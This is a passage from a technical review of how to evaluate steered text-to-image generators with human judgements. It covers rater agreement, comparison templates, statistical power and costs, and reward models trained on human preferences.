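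Four generators are enough to show that neither measure can replace human judgements, but too few to estimate how often the measures fail. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that researchers still often choose automatic measures because they are popular, without checking them against human judgements.

### How many prompts and raters

Otani and colleagues also tested whether a smaller study would have given the same ranking. They drew a random subset of the 1,000 captions, recalculated each generator's average scores, and repeated this 500 times for each subset size. With few captions, the generators' score ranges overlapped and the ranking could easily change.

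The paper gives two different thresholds for a stable ranking. The survey section cites this experiment as showing that more than 500 samples are necessary, but the section on the experiment gives more than 100 prompts as the threshold for these four generators. Each generator made one image per prompt, so counting images instead of prompts doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The likely explanation is that some pairs of generators are much closer than others. The smallest difference in fidelity is 0.37 points, between GLIDE and CogView2, but the smallest difference in faithfulness is only 0.18 points, between LAFITE and CogView2. If scores vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of one point, a random 100 prompts would reverse GLIDE and CogView2 on fidelity about 0.4% of the time, and LAFITE and CogView2 on faithfulness about 10% of the time. With 500 prompts, the second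 figure would fall to 0.2%. So 100 prompts are enough for the larger difference, but 500 is safer for a complete ranking on both qualities. Other generators may need different numbers of prompts.

To study how the number of raters affects results, Otani and colleagues chose 13 captions and collected 60 ratings for each photograph and each matching Stable Diffusion image. Random subsets with few ratings per image sometimes put Stable Diffusion ahead of the photographs on faithfulness. The captions came from images that had divided raters in a pilot, so this problem should be smaller for ordinary images. As a cautious rule, they suggest that studies with few ratings trust only differences above 0.5 points. GLIDE's lead over CogView2 in fidelity would be too small to trust under this rule.

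### Grades or side-by-side comparisons

Otani and colleagues recommend grading each image separately, although they accept that comparing images is easier for raters and tends to give more consistent results. They argue that an image can win just because its rival is weak. Rival models also become outdated quickly, and win rates against different rivals can't be compared over time.

Their own pilot weakens the last argument, because Stable Diffusion's mean fidelity varied from 2.65 to 3.81 depending on who rated it. That 1.16-point difference is larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion and CogView2 in the main experiment. Ratings from two studies are therefore comparable only if the raters are similar, and even then people's standards may rise as they get used to better images.

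*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test of grading images against comparing them in pairs. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert graded the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers then converted each expert's grades and comparisons into separate rankings. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons, with a Kendall's W (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.795, versus 0.697 for grades. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

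The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 grades. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even when the number of judgements was equalised. The researchers still needed some grades to fix the scale, because comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting is excellent or merely better than the others.

The case for grading images separately is stronger when there are many models, because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Ten generators make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. For this reason, *DISRQAD* (2026), a study of enlarged images, used comparisons only in a pilot and graded the full dataset. But the basic test of steering involves just two generators, the steered model and the original, and the original is the right baseline however old it is. Side-by-side comparison therefore suits this test better, and separate grades for faithfulness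 and fidelity can help explain the result.

### How the template and the prompts change the order

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested four ways of asking people how faithfully the same images matched their prompts. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen on about 2,000 prompts. Half came from existing datasets, resampled to cover a wider range of skills. The researchers wrote most of the other half with a language model to test 12 skills, divided into 36 narrower ones. Counting prompts, for example, range from "2 cats" to "1 cat and 2 dogs", and a harder shape prompt is "a square made of smaller letters g".

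Each item received three ratings under each template. Forty people gave about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours, or about 90 seconds per answer. The table shows the lowest and highest alpha across generators, or across pairs of generators for the side-by-side template.

| What the rater does | α, existing prompts | α, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the match from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
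| Marks each word of the prompt as matched or not | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Answers a list of questions about the image | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Chooses the more faithful of two images | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

The two detailed templates produced the most consistent agreement, and marking words took only about 30 seconds longer than giving a grade. Grades were harder to interpret. For the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat", three raters saw the same flaw but gave the image 2, 3 and 4. Detailed questions can also be flawed. For "A church without a steeple", the software generated a question about whether the church had a steeple, so a faithful image could lose points.

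Wiles and colleagues go too far in concluding that the side-by-side template seems less reliable. Careful raters will split between two equally faithful images, so alpha will be low, whereas they will easily agree on grades for one very good and one very bad image. Marking many words also averages out some of each rater's mistakes. The low alpha is a good reason to collect more judgements per pair, but it doesn't show that grades would be better at detecting a small improvement.

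The choice of template changed which model won. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was significantly ahead of Imagen in the grades and word marks, while Imagen was significantly ahead in the questions and side-by-side choices. Part of this difference may come from how the analysis handled "unsure" ratings, which made up 44% of the ratings for Imagen in the word-marking task, compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

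The model with the highest average score also depended on the prompts, with SDXL first on the existing prompts and Muse first on the skill prompts. SDXL's apparent lead over Muse was mostly not statistically significant, and Wiles and colleagues judged Muse the best model overall.

Many of the conflicts disappeared when the team kept only prompts on which raters agreed fairly well. For the skill prompts, this left 725 of about 1,000, and all four templates then gave the same order. However, the filter tends to keep simple requests. Among the existing prompts, those with especially high agreement averaged 54 characters, against 173 for those with high disagreement. Someone testing a steered model on the filtered set could therefore miss an improvement or decline on the long, complicated prompts that many users write.

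Even on the filtered prompts, grades, word marks and questions each predicted the side-by-side result for only about 70% of image pairs. Two templates can therefore produce the same ranking of generators but different results for many individual pairs. These differences matter for steering because the individual judgements are also the training data.

The Gecko ratings confirm that CLIP is a weak measure of faithfulness. Its scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.26 with people's ratings of individual images, and when Wiles and colleagues used it to rank the generators, the resulting rankings counted some wins as losses.

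### Different questions for different qualities

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) fits the task to the quality being judged. The same six experts judged images in several ways. When they graded visible faults from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.39, and the highest and lowest grades were at least two points apart for 62% of images. When they painted over the faults with a brush instead, alpha rose to 0.82 and large disagreements disappeared.

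The brush score leaves little room for large disagreements, so their disappearance is weak evidence that raters agree. The score is based on the share of the image that a rater marks, and faults are usually small. A disagreement counted as large only if it covered 40% of the scale, but the average scores in the final comparison of four generators ran from 0.995 to 0.998. The brush is good for finding faults, but area is a poor measure of how serious they are, because a small fault such as a sixth finger can ruin a portrait.

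Reference pictures help raters answer questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products. Raters answered "unsure" to 63% of these questions without reference pictures, but to only 2.5% with three pictures beside the image. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, and then to 0.64 when raters could give a graded answer instead of yes or no.

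Some qualities, such as diversity, can't be judged from a single image. A steered generator could win most comparisons while producing almost the same picture from every seed, and raters who saw one image from each generator would not notice. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Raters see two sets of images and decide which is more diverse, or whether they are equally diverse.

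The researchers first built image sets with known answers. For flowers, one set showed roses in eight colours and another showed eight kinds of red flower. When raters were asked only to choose the more diverse set, they matched the intended answer 30% of the time for sets of four images, about what guessing would achieve. When the question named the attribute, such as colour, accuracy rose to 82.5%. For sets of eight, naming the attribute raised accuracy from 26.7% to 53.3%, and accuracy reached 77.9% when raters first counted the different colours.

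Albuquerque and colleagues compared five generators on 86 combinations of an object and an attribute. For each pair of generators and each combination, five people judged ten pairs of eight-image sets. Alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. The ten pairs of sets reused the same 20 images per generator, so they weren't independent, and the researchers sensibly reduced them to a single verdict per combination before testing for significance. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 came out best. The results were the same with 74 combinations, but with only 24 the difference between Imagen 3 and the older Imagen 2.5 was no longer significant.

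This method works only if researchers know which kinds of variety matter. It would miss a steered generator that varies the colour of a flower but always puts it in the same vase. Common automatic measures don't solve the problem either. In *RA-ClipScore* (2026), people judged which of two sets better matched the diversity of a reference set, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.50 with FID and 0.49 with CLIPScore.

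### Whether reporting has improved

The best recent papers report much more than those in the 2023 survey. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) describes using 200 test cases and five raters per question, hiding the generators' names and randomising their order, and reports an alpha of 0.88. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) gives alpha separately for each quality, and its confidence intervals account for several ratings sharing a prompt. Some model papers have also improved. *Alchemist* (2025), which introduced a dataset for fine-tuning generators, used trained raters, three judgements per pair and a significance test for each of four qualities.

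Papers also differ in how they handle disagreement. *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) collected extra ratings, up to six in total, for images whose three faithfulness grades differed by two points or more. This makes the average more reliable, but agreement measured afterwards can look better than it originally was. *KnowVis* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating its alpha of 0.72 from the ratings made before anyone reviewed the disagreements.

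*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) states that its 12 raters were unpaid students from the researchers' own group and that no ethics committee reviewed the study. Disclosing this doesn't make the study stronger, but it lets readers consider that the raters may have known what result the researchers hoped for.

These examples don't show what a typical paper does, and most come from benchmarks, whose main purpose is evaluation. No one seems to have repeated the 2023 survey for image generators recently, so the closest evidence comes from research on long-form text. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 15% of papers with human evaluation omitted the sample size, 23% omitted the number of raters and only 46% reported agreement. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If image papers are similar, reporting has improved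 since 2023 but is still often too poor for readers to check the result.

### What a report must state

Otani and colleagues offer a template for reporting the raters, questions, payment and agreement. A test of steering needs a few more details, mainly about the images and the treatment of ties:

- The number of prompts, where they came from, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any results.
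- The exact versions and settings of both generators, the seeds, and how many images each generator made per prompt. If a person or a program selected the best ones, the report must explain how.
- The full instructions, questions and answer labels, with a picture of the screen. The report should say whether raters could declare a tie, whether they knew which generator made each image, and whether its position was random.
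- How many people took part, how the researchers recruited, screened and paid them, and whether they had any connection to the project.
- The number of judgements per image or pair, the most that any one person gave, and how many the researchers discarded and why.
- Agreement for each question, calculated before anyone resolved disagreements.
- Wins, losses and ties as separate counts, the rule for combining several raters' answers, and a margin of error that allows for judgements sharing a prompt or a rater.
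- The individual judgements and the images, with an anonymous code for each rater, so that other people can repeat the analysis with different choices.

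## How many judgements a comparison needs, and what they cost

If a test finds no significant difference between a steered model and the original, either steering had very little effect or the test was too small to detect its effect. The evaluator needs to know the test's power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual aim is 90% power, with a 5% risk of finding a significant difference when the two models are equally good.

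### From a margin to a number

Suppose raters make n independent judgements, and the steered model's true win rate is 50% plus a margin δ. The measured win rate will scatter around the true one with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the measured rate to pass that line 90% of the time, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out:

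δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 3.24²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements. The costs below use the $0.05 per rating that Otani and colleagues paid.

| True win rate | Judgements for 90% power | Judgements for 80% power | Cost at 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 | 19,600 | $1,310 |
| 53% | 2,900 | 2,200 | $146 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 780 | $53 |
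| 60% | 260 | 200 | $13 |
| 70% | 66 | 49 | $3 |

A study with too few judgements can mislead even when it finds an effect. If the true win rate is 55% and raters make only 100 judgements, the result will be significant about 17% of the time. Significance requires about 60 wins, so every study that reaches it will report a margin over 50% that is at least twice as large as the real one.

### Can a better choice of prompts reduce the number?

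Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, derives the same formula and asks whether evaluators could get by with fewer judgements by distributing them more cleverly among prompts. The analysis measures how much information each judgement provides for telling the true win rate apart from a coin toss. For a small margin this is about 2δ² units, or 0.005 at a win rate of 55%. Adding up all the judgements gives a total, K. Lee proves that for any test, the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real difference add up to at least

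½ · e^(−K)

Keeping these risks to 5% and 10% therefore requires a K of at least 1.2. The ordinary test, with 2.63/δ² judgements, has a K of about 5.3, so the bound is too loose to replace the formula. It does show that even a better statistical test would need a number of judgements that grows in proportion to 1/δ².

The margin between two models usually varies from one kind of prompt to another. If the models could differ on any kind, the safest plan is to judge each kind in proportion to how common it is, because any kind that gets less than its share might be the one where they differ. Lee proves that no other plan does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

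When two models differ mainly on a few kinds of prompt, collecting more judgements on those kinds can reduce the total needed. Lee proposes using a small share of the judgements to screen every kind, keeping the 10–30% of kinds with the largest apparent margins in either direction, and using the rest on those. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds. Raters prefer the steered model 70% of the time on prompts about hands and on prompts with written text, and have no preference on the other eight. The overall win rate is 54%, which takes about 1,640 judgements to detect. Lee's method needs about 23 judgements on each kind for screening, then 66 more across the two kinds it keeps, or roughly 300 in total.

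The saving is less certain than this suggests, because a win rate from 23 judgements has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A kind of prompt on which the models don't really differ can easily be picked over one on which they differ a lot. The final result is also narrower, since it can show that people prefer how the steered model draws hands, but not how often they prefer the model in ordinary use.

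Lee tried the plan on existing votes about chatbots. It didn't help on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two answers to their own prompts. On MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, it raised the average power over 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are close to the 5% of tests that would give a significant result if the two models were identical, so neither plan was much use with so few judgements.

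The win rate can also miss a difference that is detectable in theory. Lee's proof that enough information makes detection possible uses a test that requires the true margin for every prompt, which an evaluator doesn't have. If the steered model has a 70% win rate on a random half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, each judgement carries plenty of information in this sense. But with one judgement per prompt and no way to know which half is which, the votes are indistinguishable from coin tosses. The information total is best understood as a limit on what any test could achieve.

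Lee also recommends carefully selected prompts when the budget is small, arguing that they produce larger margins. The data only partly support this. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, and near-ties (margins of 0.10 or less) made up three of 15 pairs on MT-Bench and six of 34 on Arena. Results did vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena, but almost every Arena prompt had only one vote, so the calculation counts differences between people as differences between prompts. It is still sensible to include plenty of prompts that test what the steering was meant to change, as long as the conclusion is limited to such prompts.

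### Ties

The formula counts only decisive judgements, so a study needs more judgements if raters can declare ties. Among the Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for the near-tied pairs, which also need the most data. At a tie rate of 20%, detecting a 55% win rate among decisive votes takes about 1,310 judgements instead of 1,050.

Dropping ties and counting each as half a win for both sides are equally efficient if the analyst calculates the standard error correctly. Half-wins shrink the margin, but they also make the votes less variable. In the example with 20% ties, the margin falls from 0.05 to 0.04, but the variance falls by a fifth, so the total is again 1,310 judgements. Lee reports that half-wins increase the number of judgements needed, citing one of the smaller Arena margins, which fell from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the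 estimate by about 60%. That estimate doesn't account for the lower variance.

Forcing raters to choose is less efficient than allowing ties if they choose at random when they see no difference. The margin still falls to 0.04 but the variance does not shrink, so the study needs about 1,640 judgements. A forced choice is worthwhile only if it reveals slight preferences that raters would otherwise report as ties.

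### How common are near-ties between images?

Lee analysed Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of people's choices between generated images, to see whether images are easier to judge than text. Lee grouped the votes by prompt and pair of models and kept the 5,016 groups with at least ten decisive votes. In 710 of them (14.2%), the measured margin was 0.10 or less. The median margin among these near-ties was 0.045, and Lee estimates that detecting a typical one would take about 1,600 judgements.

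The formula for 90% power gives about 1,300 for that margin, and 1,600 corresponds to 95% power. A more serious problem is that ten votes are far too few to measure a margin this small, because the standard error is about 0.16, which is larger than the whole range that counts as a near-tie.

With exactly ten votes, a near-tie means that one side won four, five or six. Two equally good options would split this way 66% of the time, so about a third of true ties would be missed. If one side's true win rate were 70%, the votes would still split this way 34% of the time. About 14% of groups would appear to be near-ties even if none were and one side had a true win rate of 79% in every group. Alternatively, up to about a quarter of the groups could be true near-ties. Many groups may have more than ten votes, which would narrow this range, but Lee gives only the minimum.

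The median has the same weakness. A 6–5 split among 11 votes gives a margin of 0.045, and no one would plan a study around such a split.

The 14.2% also comes from an analysis of single prompts, so it doesn't mean that one in seven tests of steering needs more than a thousand judgements. A steered model could be almost tied with the original on many prompts and still have a good overall win rate because it is clearly better on the rest.

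### More prompts or more raters

The formula assumes judgements are independent. Lee checked this for Arena and found that allowing for repeated prompts made no difference, but more than 99.9% of prompts there appeared only once for a given pair of models. Most image studies ask several people about the same pair of images, and their answers are correlated because they all see the same flaws, such as a badly drawn hand.

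The usual correction uses the correlation ρ between two raters' answers about the same prompt. With P prompts and R raters for each, the effective sample size is

n_eff = PR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

Every judgement counts in full when ρ is 0, and extra raters add no information when ρ is 1. When two models are evenly matched overall, two raters agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2. A ρ of 0.3 therefore means they agree 65% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate Xu and colleagues found between their hired annotators. Agreement can be higher with experts. Zhao and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.37 for individual comparisons of the Chinese paintings.

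The table shows what different designs can detect with 90% power if ρ is 0.3.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Judgements | Effective sample size | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.1% |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 | 55.8% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 57.6% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 63.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 597 | 56.6% |

Going from five raters to 20 on the same 200 prompts quadruples the cost but lowers the detectable win rate by only one percentage point. Even with unlimited raters, the effective sample size for 200 prompts cannot exceed P/ρ, or 667. Extra raters make the result for those 200 prompts more precise but provide no information about other prompts.

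Agreement between raters reduces the effective sample size, because once one careful person has judged a pair, a second careful person adds less information than a judgement of a new pair would. If raters agree because they are careful, the margin between the generators will probably be larger too, which more than makes up for the smaller effective sample size.

The best number of raters depends on the cost of adding a prompt compared with the cost of one more judgement. For a fixed budget it is

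R = √[(cost per prompt / cost per judgement) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Generating images is cheap. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) puts the cost of 232,000 images at $185.60, or less than a tenth of a cent each. If judgements cost $0.05 each and ready-made prompts are plentiful, the formula gives a value below one, so each prompt should get a single rater. If an expert has to write and check each prompt for $1, about seven raters per prompt is best. Some prompts should still get a second rater, because otherwise the evaluator can't measure agreement or identify careless raters. A second judgement on 200 of 1,000 prompts would be enough.

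Published studies often have a smaller effective sample size than their number of judgements suggests. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a 2025 paper on faster image generation, had 33 people make 25 comparisons for each of three models, for a total of 2,475 judgements, or 825 per model. If everyone saw the same 25 pairs, and judgements of the same pair had a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective sample size per model was only 78. The smallest win rate a study of that size can reliably detect is about 68%, compared with 56% for 825 independent judgements.

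The error margin should account for ρ, the correlation between votes on the same prompt. In *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), three people judged each pair on 200 prompts, and the researchers calculated the margin with a bootstrap over prompts. A computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the win rate using all the votes for each prompt drawn. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because votes on the same prompt are always sampled together, this method doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

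Judgements by the same person are also related, since a rater who likes saturated colours will tend to favour them throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested this effect in simulations with ratings of text. Accounting for each rater's habits increased the number of ratings needed, and on one dataset the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. An image study can limit the problem by recruiting many people and capping the number of judgements each one makes.

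An ambiguous instruction or an unusually lucky training run could bias every judgement towards one model. Lee shows that if all the judgements share a correlation of just 0.001, the effective sample size can never reach 1,000, so no number of votes will give 90% power to detect a win rate of 55%. To learn whether a steering method works in general, and not just whether one steered model is better, researchers have to repeat the training and test several models.

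### Why some studies recommend many raters

Two simulation studies appear to give the opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough, but usually with more than ten per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, which is based on that second study, says that at least ten raters are needed. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* puts the usual number at one to five.

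Both studies use language data, such as people's ratings of how toxic comments are and how safe chatbot conversations are. In the simulations, one model answers as people do and another gives distorted answers. The test has to show which is closer to the human ratings, which is different from what a preference test measures. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a model that reproduces that split beats one that doesn't, and measuring the split takes many ratings of the same comment.

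The results depend on the measure. Pandita and colleagues found that for accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with the majority's, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. Homan and colleagues also tested a measure that counts the items on which one model comes closer than the other. This measure, the closest in their study to a win rate, benefited more from extra items than from extra raters.

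Some of the recommended designs would make little sense for images. On the toxicity data, measuring the full spread of opinion took only 1,000 ratings, with 120 raters per comment, or about eight comments. That works in a simulation that draws every comment from the same simple distribution, but eight prompts could not represent what people ask an image generator to draw.

The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the raters did, so part of the benefit attributed to extra ratings may come from seeing more of each model's output. The equivalent for images would be to generate several images per prompt from different seeds and have a different person judge each pair. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

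For estimating an overall win rate, the budget should go to more prompts first. Having many raters per prompt helps show whether people disagree about the steering itself. A 55% win rate could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the new model, or that 55% of people love its glossy style and 45% can't stand it. A developer might want to release the model to everyone in the first case and offer it as an option in the second.

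### From judgements to a budget

The price of a judgement depends on how long it takes and how much the rater earns. Wiles and colleagues' 90-second faithfulness tasks would cost $0.25 each instead of $0.05 at the roughly $10 an hour that Otani and colleagues' raters earned. Platform fees, screening and discarded work are extra.

One comparison is cheap, but a research project usually needs more than one. Suppose a team compares its steered model with the original, with best-of-N and with a rival method. If it asks about overall preference, faithfulness and fidelity at each of five checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), it needs 45 comparisons. The table gives the cost of 90% power to detect a win rate of 55%.

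| Study | Judgements | At $0.05 | At $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, one rater per prompt | 1,050 | $53 | $263 |
| One comparison, five raters per prompt (ρ = 0.3) | 2,310 | $116 | $578 |
| Three baselines | 3,150 | $158 | $788 |
| Three baselines, three criteria, five checkpoints | 47,300 | $2,360 | $11,800 |
| The same, corrected for 45 tests | 92,900 | $4,640 | $23,200 |

The last row corrects for running 45 tests. At the 5% level, these would produce about two false alarms on average if steering had no effect. Dividing the 5% by 45 prevents this but almost doubles the number of judgements per comparison.

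Most teams can avoid the higher costs by choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the others as secondary. They can also select a checkpoint with a small study or an automatic score, then test only that one with new prompts and votes. Reusing the votes that selected the checkpoint would overstate its win rate. For example, if five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the original and each gets 1,050 independent votes, the highest observed win rate will average 51.8%.

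Asking raters about an extra criterion takes less time than showing them an extra pair, because they are already looking at the images. The experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues judged five qualities each time they saw a pair. They spent 108 hours on comparisons, or about 42 seconds per viewing and 8.5 seconds per judgement. However, a rater's opinion about one quality can influence their answers about the others, so three criteria judged together are weaker evidence than three separate studies.

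Expert work can cost much more when it involves more than choosing an image. For *Evaluating the Evaluators*, 15 people with experience in photography, AI-generated images and visual quality received about $10 an hour, or about $15,000 in total, which implies some 1,500 hours of work. That total covered about 18,000 questions with answers, most of which an expert wrote and at least three others checked, so a preference study would not have the same price. At the pace of the painting experts, 1,500 hours would cover about 127,000 comparisons at $0.12 each. Specialists in most fields charge far more than $10 an hour. At $50, one comparison would cost about $0.59, and the 1,050 needed for a 55% win rate would cost about $620.

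Time can be a tighter limit than money. The same project allowed each expert at most 30 images a day to prevent fatigue. At that rate, 15 experts could judge 225 pairs a day, so 1,050 pairs would take them five days. For *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026), 15 people with graduate degrees spent 50 days filtering and comparing images, with ten judgements of each pair. A team that wants human results for every checkpoint during training can't wait that long.

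Automatic scoring is fast and costs very little. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* estimates that the 959,000 human preferences in version 2 of Pick-a-Pic would cost $47,950 at $0.05 each. Labelling its own smaller set of images with five reward models cost less than $20. Reward models are cheap to use partly because others have already paid for the human judgements used to train them.

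### Choosing which pairs to judge

When a study ranks many images or generators, it doesn't have to compare every pair. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) describes four ways to choose:

- Random selection takes a random subset of the pairs.
- Sorting treats the judgements as steps in a sorting algorithm. If every answer were reliable, it could rank 20 generators with about 70 comparisons instead of 190.
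- Active selection uses the answers so far to choose the next pair, usually one whose result is still uncertain.
- Predictive selection sends some pairs to people and has a program predict the rest.

Zhao and colleagues had 50 paintings in each category, and their experts judged only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs. To check that this was enough, the team had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judge all 1,225 pairs in the experts' place. Rankings from 612 of its judgements correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from the full set.

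This is good evidence that the second half of the model's judgements added little to its ranking. It is weaker evidence about people, who may be less consistent than the model. The two rankings also share half their data, so they would agree somewhat even if the judgements were very noisy. And a high correlation across 50 paintings of widely varying quality doesn't mean the method can separate two of nearly equal quality, which is the usual problem when testing a steered model.

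None of these methods reduces the work when there are only two generators, because there is only one pair of generators to compare. An automatic judge can still help. In prediction-powered inference, the judge evaluates a very large number of image pairs and people evaluate a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's win rate plus a correction:

win rate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human − judge) on the sample

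If the judge favours glossy images, the correction removes that bias. How many human judgements this saves depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. A judge that matches 70% of votes has a correlation of about 0.4 with them. With the best weighting, the number of human judgements needed falls by 0.4², or 16%, from 1,050 to about 880. The reduction can't be much larger when people agree with each other only 65% of the time.

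*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for dividing a budget between a cheap automatic rater and human raters without biasing the estimate, and finds the largest savings where some examples are much harder than others. Active selection chooses pairs based on earlier votes, so the usual error margins may no longer be right. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides a correction for rankings of language models.

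For a complicated design, simulation is often easier than a formula. Researchers assume a plausible true result, generate artificial votes with realistic ties and disagreements, run the planned analysis, and repeat this many times. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) planned a listening study this way. Its simulations recovered the correct ranking 87% of the time with a sample size of 60 and 92% of the time with 80. The target was 90%, so the researchers set 80 as the minimum and aimed for about 100.

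### Planning with a pilot and reporting a null result

Researchers should set the margin in the formula to the smallest improvement that would matter in practice, and choose it before collecting any votes. Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements, but a pilot of that size is too imprecise. In the worked example, 56% of 50 pilot votes favour one model, and the formula gives 731 judgements. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the study might need only 66 judgements, or there might be no difference to find. A pilot is still good for testing the instructions and estimating the tie rate and the time per judgement.

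Lee argues that if the main study finds no significant difference, researchers should usually call it underpowered rather than conclude that the models are equal. This is right when the study was too small to find an improvement that matters. But putting the study's own measured margin into the formula is the wrong way to check this, because a result that isn't significant has a measured margin below 0.98/√n. The formula will therefore always give a required number of judgements at least 2.7 times the number the study had, so every null result would look underpowered, however large the study.

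It is better to report the interval and the margin that the study was able to detect. For example, suppose five raters judge each of 200 prompts and prefer the steered model 52% of the time. A useful report would read:

The steered model won 52% of 1,000 judgements on 200 prompts (95% interval 47.4% to 56.6%, adjusted for having five judgements per prompt). The study had 90% power to detect a true win rate of 57.6%. Raters showed no clear preference, but the result does not rule out a true win rate up to about six percentage points above 50%.

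Claiming that the models are equally good requires a stricter test. Researchers first choose a range of win rates that they consider close enough to 50%, such as 47% to 53%, then show that the 90% interval for the win rate lies entirely inside it. If the models are equal, a study needs about 3,000 independent judgements to have a 90% chance of passing this test.

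## Reward models trained on human choices

Developers use reward models in place of people during training, and researchers use them to test whether steering has worked. A reward model that agrees with people on 65% or 70% of image pairs can be good enough for some of these uses but badly misleading for others.

### Learning from one pair

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward in a typical way. The prompts and images that their annotators ranked came from DiffusionDB, a public collection. The team built the scorer from BLIP, an existing network that matches pictures with captions, by adding a small final layer that turns its output into a single number.

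Suppose that the prompt is "a fox reading a newspaper" and the annotator preferred image A to image B, but the network scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives A a win probability P of 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 43%. The loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.85. The training program then works out how the loss changes with A's score:

slope = −(1 − P) = −0.57

The slope for B's score has the same size but the opposite sign, so the program adjusts the network's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. If A's score moves to 0.4 and B's to 0.3, P rises to 52% and the loss falls to 0.64. The program repeats this over many thousands of pairs.

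The adjustment is tiny when the network already scores the winner much higher, and largest when the network strongly contradicts the label. This is efficient when the label is right, but a careless click or an unusual taste can also cause a large adjustment, so the worst labels can distort the scores most. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the network predict a mean and a spread for each score. Without the spread, a lead of 3 points gives a win probability of 95%, and a label that contradicts it produces a loss of 3.0. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 81% and the loss to 1.7.

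The last step is to test the reward model on prompts not used in training. Researchers have to hold out whole prompts rather than individual pairs, because the pairs from one ranking share images. Xu and colleagues held out 466 prompts with 6,399 pairs. ImageReward gave the annotator's preferred image the higher score 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for plain BLIP and 54.8% for CLIP. The test prompts came from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so accuracy for a typical annotator might be slightly lower. Training on 8,000 prompts instead of 1,000 raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

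### Who made the choices

Five datasets were used to train most of the well-known scorers. Pick-a-Pic, in which Lee looked for near-ties, comes from a web application whose users wrote their own prompts and chose between two images. Its scorer, PickScore, is a version of CLIP retrained on those choices. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the dataset HPDv2 and the scorer HPSv2, and Ma and colleagues followed with HPDv3 and HPSv3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, built the dataset MHP and the scorer MPS.

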